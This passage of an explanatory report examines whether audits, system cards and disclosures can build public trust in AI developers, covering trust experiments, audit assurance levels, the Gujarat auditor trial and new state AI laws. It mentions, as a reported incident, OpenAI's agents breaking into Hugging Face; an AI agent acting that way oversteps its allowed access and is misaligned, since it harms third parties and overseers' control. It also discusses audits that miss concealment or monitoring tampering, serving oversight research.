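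Half of each group would also read a reply by a real critic of the developer. Everyone would answer the same questions beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later. The questions would cover whether the model is safe and whether the developer is competent, cares about the public and would admit to a dangerous flaw. Participants could also bet a small payment on whether the developer will disclose its next serious incident before a journalist does, which would come closer to measuring their willingness to depend on the developer.

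Adding two more groups would test whether people notice the quality of an audit. Both would see the same mark, but one would read that the auditor had spent three weeks on the model, and the other that the auditor had spent a year on it with full access to the company's records. If both groups ended up equally trusting, people would be responding to the mark rather than to the quality of the audit.

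The Bayesian account predicts that belief in the model's safety will increase from group 2 to group 5. The value-similarity account predicts that opinions of the company's motives will hardly change unless people learn that it chose to give up control over publication. If people in groups 4 and 5 trusted the company more than those in group 1, and still did a month later after hearing from a critic, the claim that safety evidence cannot build trust in AI developers would be wrong. If their belief in the model's safety rose but their trust in the company did not, the result would not refute the claim, and people would still have learned something useful from the audits.

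The effects might be small, so researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 for the five groups in the table, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. At the €3.07 that Tausch and colleagues paid each participant, one round of questions would cost about €25,000, much less than a single limited audit.

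## Other ways of building trust that have been tested

Besides publishing tests or paying for an audit, a developer that wants the public's trust can admit uncertainty and self-interest, apologise when something goes wrong, let other people influence its decisions, or give an outside body power over it. Researchers have studied versions of all these approaches, but mostly with official statistics, energy companies and imaginary job applicants, and many of the participants were students.

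### Openness about uncertainty

Safety reports contain a lot of uncertainty, and a company may fear that admitting it will look like incompetence. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with another 1,531.

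In the first online experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Each text gave an estimate from an official report. Some people read only the estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated the number and the report's writers on seven-point scales.

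| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain to people, but they trusted the writers just as much. Their trust in the number fell slightly, which could be due to chance. The vague sentence lowered trust in both the number and the writers. In the second experiment, it again lowered trust in the number, but not in the writers. Halving or doubling the width of the range made little difference, perhaps because readers didn't know how wide a normal range would be.

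*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people shown Covid-19 statistics. Giving a range with a statistic may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

People can react in opposite ways even when average trust does not change. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier American studies found that between 25 and 49 per cent of people saw numerical ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

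A developer therefore has little to lose by giving ranges, but it should not expect them to create trust. Ranges are also harder to produce for AI. A statistician can calculate a range for unemployment from survey data, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. Anthropic describes that risk in words such as "low", which are closer to the vague sentence than to the range.

Uncertainty about a statistic is also fairly harmless news, whereas a safety report may give people a reason to avoid the product. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) studied this harder case in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Clear information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered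 trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

This is good evidence that candour can build trust, but it also had a drawback that a health authority can accept more easily than a company can, because the authority doesn't earn money from each dose. A developer that disclosed a serious flaw might gain trust but lose customers, and its managers would notice the lost customers before the added trust.

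### Openness about motives

People also wonder why a company is telling them something. Dutch psychologists studied this with carbon capture and storage, which captures carbon dioxide at power plants and stores it underground. They asked 264 Dutch people about one real organisation each, either an environmental group or an industrial company with a stake in the technology. People trusted the environmental groups more (5.02 against 4.27 on a seven-point scale), although they considered both kinds of organisation about equally competent (4.67 against 4.65). They thought the companies mainly wanted profit or a better image, and the environmental groups mainly wanted to serve the public. In the statistical analysis, these beliefs about motives accounted for the difference in trust.

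This finding is consistent with Eiser and White's surveys, in which people doubted companies' motives more than their knowledge. Like those surveys, it cannot show whether the distrust or the belief about motives came first.

The psychologists also ran an experiment with 51 students, who read part of a report in which industrial companies argued for carbon storage. The arguments differed between groups.

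| Arguments the companies gave | Trust in the companies | Perceived honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Two economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Students trusted the companies least when the companies gave only environmental reasons. Trust was more than a point higher when the companies also gave a commercial reason. An earlier experiment with 78 students included environmental groups as well as companies. Across both, trust averaged 4.12 when the argument matched the motive people expected and 3.55 when it did not, a difference just short of statistical significance.

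These experiments were small, with about 17 students reading each version of the companies' report. Everyone read some argument, so the results cannot show whether admitting self-interest raised trust or claiming pure motives lowered it. Even the most trusted companies scored only around the middle of the scale.

In 1995, the oil company Shell wanted to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure, in the deep sea. Shell argued that the environmental risk was negligible. Greenpeace pointed out that sinking the structure was cheap, and the public sided with Greenpeace, although deep-sea disposal was probably the better option. Based on their findings, the psychologists suggest that more people would have accepted Shell's position if it had admitted its economic interest. That is plausible, but there is no way to test it for this dispute.

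People may be just as suspicious of an AI developer that presents its safety reports purely as a service to humanity. The developer could say that it also hopes to reassure customers and regulators, which most readers will assume anyway. None of these experiments tested such a statement from an AI company, but it would be easy to try.

Admitting a commercial motive may not help a company that people already consider dishonest. In another Dutch experiment, 75 students read about an unnamed organisation with a reputation for either honesty or dishonesty. When the organisation had a reputation for dishonesty, students' acceptance of carbon storage averaged 3.59 on a seven-point scale if it supported the technology and 4.72 if it opposed it. Because students' views shifted against the organisation's position, a developer with a bad enough reputation could harm its product by vouching for it.

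A companion experiment with 73 students is more encouraging for developers. Students who read that the organisation was knowledgeable and often accurate rated their trust in it at 5.24 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.52 among those who read that its knowledge was limited and its information not always accurate. This suggests that evidence of competence can build trust when people know little else about an organisation. However, "often accurate" may also have suggested honesty, and the result may not apply to AI developers because most people already know that they have something to sell.

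### Admitting wrongdoing

A company that apologizes admits it was at fault, which should lower trust, but it also promises to behave better. If it denies fault instead, it makes no such promise and hopes people will believe it is innocent.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apology with denial by asking 200 students to imagine that they were hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had once understated a client's income on a tax return. She had supposedly done this because she did not know the rules in some versions, and on purpose in others. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

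The apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, but the denial worked better when she was accused of deceit. Students who saw her deny the deceit considered her more honest, were more willing to hire her and would have given her more responsibility.

Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. One success is good evidence of ability, and one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence because competent people sometimes make mistakes. But people assume that only a dishonest person would cheat, so they treat one proven deceit as strong evidence of dishonesty. One honest act is weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

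This reasoning suggests that the asymmetry principle, under which bad news outweighs good news, applies when people judge honesty but not necessarily when they judge skill.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Students trusted her less when the ruling contradicted what she had said. But on most measures, an applicant who had falsely denied deliberate cheating did almost as well as one who had confessed to it. Kim and colleagues worry that this leniency rewards lying. Neither denying nor confessing fully restored the trust the applicant had before the accusation.

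Refusing to comment seems to be a poor choice in both situations. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, ran two laboratory studies with participants from two countries and found that silence has the drawbacks of both other responses. A person who stays silent does nothing to counter the suspicion of guilt and promises no improvement.

#### Companies that apologise

Findings about job applicants may not apply to companies, and the results for companies conflict. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) had 282 students at a Swedish university read newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In some articles, the accusation was unproven and the supposed recipients denied it. In others, a hidden camera had filmed an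 official taking the money. Renergi then either apologised or denied the bribery.

Students who read the company's denial thought better of its honesty and goodwill than those who read its apology, even when they had read about the film. Fuoli and colleagues had expected the apology to work better when the evidence was strong. The denial was also about as good as the apology at restoring students' belief in the company's ability and their willingness to depend on it.

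Most earlier experiments had found that apologies were better for a company's image, but Fuoli and colleagues point out that those experiments mainly concerned accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products. People may see an accident as a failure of competence, which would make those results consistent with the ones from the job interview. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, based on an experiment with 368 people, calls apology a "double-edged sword" after an ethical failure. An apology gains trust because people find it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, but it also loses trust in another way. *An Empirical Examination Of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six responses in a study of customers and found apology and denial the most effective, so it doesn't settle which of the two is better.

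The Swedish students filled in their questionnaires within about 20 minutes and never learned whether Renergi was guilty. When a real company denies wrongdoing, journalists and courts may spend years looking for evidence against it. The experiment therefore gives little support for lying, even from a purely selfish point of view. It does show that trust measured straight after a message can be a bad guide to trustworthiness.

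In all these experiments, the accusation came from someone else. An AI developer that uses its system card to report a fault may be disclosing something nobody had accused it of. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested this kind of disclosure in *Stealing thunder* and found that people considered a company more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when another party revealed it first. This fits the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, in which a bad report makes readers more confident that the company is candid.

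Whether disclosing a fault helps an AI developer may depend on how people interpret the fault. People who see the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a technical failure may give OpenAI credit for admitting it, while those who see recklessness may treat the admission as proof of it. Both the company and its critics have some influence over which interpretation people choose.

### Having a say

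People tend to consider a decision fairer when they have had a chance to speak. They may hope to influence the result, and being heard is also a sign of respect. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some participants give their opinion before an authority decided, others only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the process the fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still judged it fairer than those who could not speak. A company could exploit this by holding consultations it intends to ignore.

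Most people will never take part in a consultation about AI and will at most hear that one took place. The Dutch psychologists tested the effect of hearing about a consultation with 40 students, who read about a board that was advising the government on carbon storage. Students rated their trust in the board at 4.71 out of 7 when it had listened to both environmental groups and industrial companies, and at 3.82 when it had listened to neither. They were also more willing to accept the advice of a board that had listened to both (5.62 against 4.61), whether it recommended carbon storage or opposed it.

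In a second experiment, with 80 students, the board listened to both sides or to only one.

| Whom the board listened to | Trust in the board | Acceptance of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups and companies | 4.55 | 5.54 |
| Environmental groups only | 3.72 | 4.59 |
| Companies only | 3.52 | 4.54 |

Dutch people generally trust environmental groups more than companies, but listening only to environmental groups did not help the board. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that consulted only critics might gain little more than one that consulted only customers. But the students were judging a public board with no product to sell, and they never learned whether it had taken any notice of what it heard.

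#### Information from opposing sides

Opposing organisations can also write the information together. In *Effective communication about complex environmental issues*, Ellemers, ter Mors and colleagues (2010) gave people the same information about carbon storage and varied whether it came from several organisations working together or from only one. In two experiments, with 75 and 66 participants, people thought the information was of higher quality when the organisations had collaborated.

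A reader can reasonably draw this conclusion without understanding the technology. If a company and an environmental group both sign a statement, each has probably removed the other's worst exaggerations. In terms of the Bayesian calculation, a joint report is less likely than the company's own to be favourable when the product is unsafe. *Dealing with Information about Complex Issues* (Ter Mors, 2009) adds that distrust of a source affects which information people choose to read, as well as how they judge it. A joint report might therefore reach people who would not open one from the company alone.

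The AI equivalent would be a safety report that a developer and one of its prominent critics wrote together, with a list of their remaining disagreements. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra was different, because SecureBio wrote its own report and OpenAI wrote the system card. The carbon storage experiments measured the perceived quality of the information, so they don't show whether a joint report would improve readers' opinion of the developer. The critic might also lose credibility. Scholderer warned that this could happen to a consumer organisation that promoted GM food.

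#### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for "GM Nation?", a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Local groups held hundreds of meetings, and about 37,000 people returned feedback forms. More than half of them said GM crops should never be grown in Britain, and more than nine in ten thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest.

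Anyone could come to a meeting or fill in a form, so strong opponents had more reason than others to take part. The organisers therefore also recruited 77 people who had not been active in the dispute. They met in small groups, spent about two weeks looking into the subject and met again. They became more willing to believe in some benefits, such as those for medicine and poorer countries. They also became more worried about the risks, whereas the deficit model implies that learning more should have reassured them.

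Independent evaluators, including Pidgeon and Poortinga, ran a national survey to see how typical the views in the debate were. The survey found the same general unease but much less firm opposition. Only about a third of people opposed GM food, and around four in ten neither supported nor opposed it. Most had never heard of the debate, so it could hardly have changed public trust across the country.

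In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle, subject to conditions. Bayer, the company behind the maize, gave up its plans within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. People who had filled in forms opposing GM crops could conclude that the government had ignored them, while the government could reply that it had never promised a referendum. Nobody measured participants' trust before the debate and again after the decision, so the decision's effect on their trust is unknown.

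Wynne's more basic objection to exercises of this kind was that institutions were inviting people to discuss the technology but not the institutions' own habits and assumptions. In 2004 the British government's ten-year plan for science named public confidence as an aim of engaging with the public. But if people distrust an institution's conduct, a debate about genes will not address the problem. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it asked the public how a chatbot should answer awkward questions, but never whether the company was releasing models too quickly.

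#### Public deliberation on AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular proposals into principles and trained a small model on them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

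The exercise gave the public real influence over a model, though not one that Anthropic sold. Anthropic tested how the exercise affected the model but not how it affected people. It did not compare participants' trust in the company with that of similar people who had not taken part, though this would have been easy to add.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a larger forum, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. This was a deliberative poll, in which researchers ask a broadly representative group for its opinions before and after it reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts. Unlike an ordinary poll, this method measures how people's views change when they think about a subject. But people can change their views of chatbots without changing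 how much they trust the company that paid for the discussion.

Biały and colleagues note that awareness of public deliberation about AI appears to influence whether people consider the use of AI legitimate. The studies they reviewed used the word "trust" more than 100 times on average, but only about a tenth focused specifically on trust. A developer could help fill this gap by announcing in advance how it would respond to the public's recommendations, then measuring trust again after following some and rejecting others.

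### Accepting outside power

A company can also give someone else the power to stop or punish it. It might accept legal liability for harm, let an independent body block a release, or make a promise that would be expensive to break. Economists have argued that this should build trust, and many people say they want it, but few experiments have tested whether it works.

In theory, a company can show that it is careful by accepting liability for accidents, because a careless company would expect to pay more. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage, and its probability is 1 per cent for a careful company and 10 per cent for a careless one. If the company has to pay for all the damage, the expected cost is $100 million for the careful company and $1 billion for the careless one. If accepting liability would bring in $300 million of extra business from people who found it reassuring,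 only the careful company would gain by accepting it. The public could then tell the two apart without reading test results.

Now suppose that neither company could pay more than $1 billion before going bankrupt. The expected costs fall to $10 million and $100 million, so both companies would gain by accepting, and the public would learn nothing. These figures are invented, but AI developers do face this problem, since the worst accidents people worry about would cost more than any developer could pay. A law that made every developer liable would also hide the difference between them. It could still make careless companies more careful, which matters more than whether the public can identify them.

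A promise is also weak evidence if the company can rewrite it. Developers have changed the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so a framework is stronger evidence if someone outside the company has to approve any changes.

Issues' *Rebuilding Public Trust in Science* includes a letter from a researcher who had supported dozens of focus groups and surveys on nanotechnology, gene editing and other new technologies. Participants rarely wanted to stop the research, but they asked for more transparency, more testing before products reached the market, and independent checks of both risks and benefits. Polls on AI have found similar support for liability and for a power to block releases, though people can want control over a company without trusting it.

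Slovic's study provides some experimental evidence that giving a local board the power to close a nuclear plant can build trust, but the plant was imaginary and participants never saw that power tested. New Mexico had a real independent monitor, but nobody has isolated its effect on trust.

Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) studied a closer case in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*. They described organisations that, after something had gone wrong, agreed to outside monitoring and to penalties if it happened again. People considered an organisation more trustworthy if it had volunteered for these terms, but it gained little if others had imposed them. The value-similarity account predicts this. Another explanation, proposed in *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020), is that voluntary efforts make people think the cause of the failure is less likely to recur. That paper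 describes two experiments on apologies, compensation and structural change.

Binding rules can also hinder trust. In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) found that people who cooperated under a binding contract attributed the cooperation to the contract and trusted each other less once it was removed. If AI developers behave well under strict regulation, the public may similarly credit the regulator. The regulation would still make the public safer, even if it did not improve the developers' reputations.

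These experiments suggest that AI developers can build trust by giving outsiders power over them before a law requires it, although none of the experiments involved a real AI company.

### How the approaches compare

The approaches with the strongest evidence are mostly those tested in settings furthest from the AI industry, and the table lists them first.

| Approach | Strength of evidence | What researchers measured | Result | Closeness to AI developers |
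|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving numerical ranges | Strong: large experiments, one of them on a news website | Trust in a number and its source | Little or no change | Low: official statistics |
| Disclosing a product's drawbacks | Fairly strong: one large study in two countries | Trust in health authorities and willingness to be vaccinated | More trust, less willingness | Medium: the authorities did not sell the product |
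| Apologising or denying | Medium: several experiments, mostly with students | Trust in a person or an invented company | Depends on the fault, and results for companies conflict | Medium |
| Admitting commercial motives | Limited: two small student experiments | Trust in companies promoting a technology | More trust than after claiming only public-spirited motives | Fairly high |
| Listening to both sides | Limited: two small student experiments | Trust in a public advisory board | More trust | Low |
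| Writing information with opponents | Limited: two small experiments | Perceived quality of the information | Higher quality | Medium |
| Accepting outside power | Limited: a few experiments, otherwise opinion and argument | Perceived trustworthiness | Higher, mainly if voluntary | Medium |
| Public deliberation on AI | Very weak for trust: trials that did not test it | Opinions about AI and a model's behaviour | Effect on trust unknown | High: real AI developers |

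## What audits and evaluations can still do, and whether trust is the right goal

Safety evidence can help the public without changing public opinion directly. A regulator can block a model that fails a test, an insurer can charge its developer more, and a journalist can report the failure. People who cannot judge the test themselves may then rely on others who can.

This indirect route can make people safer more easily than it can make them more trusting. British and American government institutes have tested some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those fixes protected people who had never heard of the institutes. For such work to build trust, people would have to know that somebody is checking and believe that a bad result would have consequences.

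### Trusting the overseers

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that ordinary people cannot form an opinion of every AI system that affects them, because there are too many and people often don't know they are dealing with one. But they can form an opinion of the rules, inspectors and penalties that surround AI as a whole. On this account, the public distrusts AI mainly because it sees few such safeguards, not because it doesn't understand the technology.

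Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to argue that a trusted system of oversight needs members who agree on what "trustworthy AI" means, in terms that relate to the public's worries. Somebody must also have the power to penalize companies that break the rules, and must use it visibly. Developers should therefore write their safety documents for expert auditors, who could build up a body of precedents much as courts do. Most people would never read the documents, but they would hear when an auditor found a harmful system and a regulator had it withdrawn.

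Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how an AI system works could reduce trust, because it implies that people need to check the system for themselves. They also consider it harmful to emphasize purely technical reasons for trust, and a system card consists largely of such reasons.

Their paper is a work of theory, and one of them worked for IBM, which sells AI. Some of the nuclear waste cases support their argument. Formal steps towards approval seem to have increased acceptance of New Mexico's repository, and Eurajoki's council relied on a regulator that had barely begun its work. But reading about a good system for tracing GM ingredients did not increase people's trust in regulators, and trust seals on AI systems worked only for people who already trusted the issuer. In Anthropic's poll, Americans trusted independent experts far more than AI companies, but trusted the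 federal government only slightly more. The indirect route therefore requires people to trust an overseer instead of the developer, which may be easier or harder depending on who the overseer is.

An overseer has to be independent of the developer, have enough access to find problems, and have the power to act on them. People must also see it use that power. If a regulator has never blocked a model, the public has no easy way to tell whether every model was safe or the regulator failed to check properly.

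### What an audit can find

Outside assessments of AI fell well short of these conditions when Brundage and colleagues reviewed them at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They tested a system once, and companies often changed the system afterwards without letting them retest it. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. The assessments focused on what models could do and paid little attention to how companies made safety decisions.

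Such an assessment can accurately describe the model it examined and still give a false impression of the company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. It may loosen a filter or give the model access to a new tool, which changes the danger without changing the model. Or it may protect its public product well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, less securely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

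To show how far readers can rely on an audit, Brundage and colleagues define their four levels of assurance as follows.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model, with its filters on or off, and some company documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
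| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, internal safety documents, interviews with staff across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Secret training of models, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
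| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | Entirely new methods of cheating |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced developers. They loosely estimate that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. SecureBio's short test of GPT-6.2 Astra probably went no deeper than level 1.

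At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. This assumption is a sensible way to save money, but distrustful members of the public doubt it. The audits that developers can get now may satisfy a customer who worries about carelessness, but they give someone who thinks the company would lie little reason to be reassured.

Lower-level audits could still be useful to insurers. Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI because they know too little about the risks to price them. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply some of the missing information, which could let developers with better safeguards get cheaper cover. That would reward caution even if the public never learned the premiums. It would do less to prevent the worst catastrophes, because an insurer limits its payouts and has no reason to charge for damage beyond the limit.

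### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order required plants that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Auditors had to be certified and to visit each plant in three seasons of the year, and they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

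However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than a proper audit of most of them would have cost. Some auditors had apparently stopped taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

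Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In each of two industrial regions, they randomly chose half the plants for a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
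- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of these reports put it just below the limit, presumably because a much lower reading would have attracted more suspicion. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false report of this kind, a reduction of about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

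The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They measured pollution and the accuracy of reports, but not whether people living near the plants came to trust the auditors or the owners. Even so, the new system reduced the chance that a dangerous plant would get a good report. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, that probability largely determined how much a good report was worth as evidence.

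Copying the system for AI would be difficult. An inspector can measure smoke again and compare it with a legal limit, but nobody has set a comparable limit for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, while AI has only a few leading developers and few groups able to examine them. Still, a public body could choose the auditor and pay it from a pool funded by all developers, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the developer only at levels 3 and 4. The Gujarat results are a good reason to require it at lower levels too, because they show that an audit can go badly wrong when the client pays for it, even if the auditor is measuring something as simple as pollution.

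### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor's findings also depend on whether the company's own staff feel free to talk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Letting outsiders examine an embarrassing failure gave the public some evidence that OpenAI was willing to be candid.

On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive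 information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say more specifically what they had done.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was, he said, his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

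Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company that gives auditors deep access needs rules about secrets and may have to dismiss people who break them, so OpenAI's explanation could be true. But if employees now think that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, METR and other evaluators will hear less bad news, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A favourable report on OpenAI would then be weaker evidence than it was before October, even if the evaluator ran the same tests and got the same scores.

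Published terms for the researchers' access would have made this dispute easier to judge, because people could have compared the researchers' conduct with them. Brundage and colleagues want written agreements that state in advance what auditors may see and how they may use it, with independent mediation for disagreements and protected channels for employees to report problems.

On November 16, OpenAI gave some evaluators a larger role by signing agreements with four independent assessors to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners, which included METR, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz concluded that the agreements fell short of that. The agreements could reasonably improve OpenAI's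 standing with people who followed only the November announcement, but might lower it with those who remembered the promise.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have made some of this disclosure compulsory. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

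New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028.

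The duty to publish frameworks adds the least, because the leading developers already published them before any state required it. Compulsory incident reports may add more, because they reveal failures that a company might otherwise keep quiet. Penalties for false statements could make a misleading safety report more expensive, although a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer that New York's law covers.

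The laws also leave out some things people worry about. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the California and New York laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems. They do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Illinois comes closest to what Knowles and Richards call for, but a legal audit requirement guarantees little by itself, since Gujarat's plants were also subject to one. Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, how much they see, and what the state does when they find something wrong.

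### Should anyone aim for trust?

Some critics think that trying to increase trust is a mistake. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more trust is a bad aim because trusting a dishonest or incompetent party does harm. She thinks organisations should aim to be trustworthy and to give people the means to judge who deserves their trust.

O'Neill also objects to asking about trust in general. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school bus. Similarly, a person could trust an AI developer to report its test scores accurately but not to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Most polls would record both opinions as one answer.

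Average trust can also be misleading because it doesn't show whether people trust the right developers. Suppose one developer is careful and another is careless. If 50 per cent of people trust each of them, average trust is 50 per cent, but people are not distinguishing between the two. If 60 per cent trust the careful developer and 20 per cent trust the careless one, the average is only 40 per cent, yet people are much better protected. Someone campaigning to increase trust in AI companies would count the first situation as better. This matters because, in the label experiments, labels on invented systems raised trust even though nobody had audited those systems.

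O'Neill is sceptical of transparency too. Publishing a lot of material reduces secrecy, but it does not stop deception, and readers who cannot assess the material are no better at deciding whom to trust. She recommends giving people evidence they can use and making oneself vulnerable to them, as a shop does when it promises to take back anything a customer doesn't like. A developer that accepted liability would do something similar.

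Her position has a practical weakness for AI, because hardly anyone outside the field can use the evidence from a virus-planning test, however well a developer presents it. To place their trust well, most people would have to rely on an auditor or a regulator, and they would need usable evidence about either one.

#### Audit as ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, gives reasons to doubt that auditors can fill this gap. It examines how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other organisations. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for checking it. Organisations responded by producing whatever records the auditors could inspect, sometimes at the expense of the work. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", which comfort outsiders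 whether or not they reveal anything. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

American companies' disclosures about AI fit his description fairly well. Just Capital's August 2026 report, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, reviewed 1,002 of the largest US companies, most of which use AI rather than develop it. Twenty-six per cent disclosed that their board oversees AI, but only 10 per cent disclosed a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Board oversight was the only thing 119 companies disclosed about AI. A company can easily report that a committee exists, but readers learn almost nothing from this about what the committee does.

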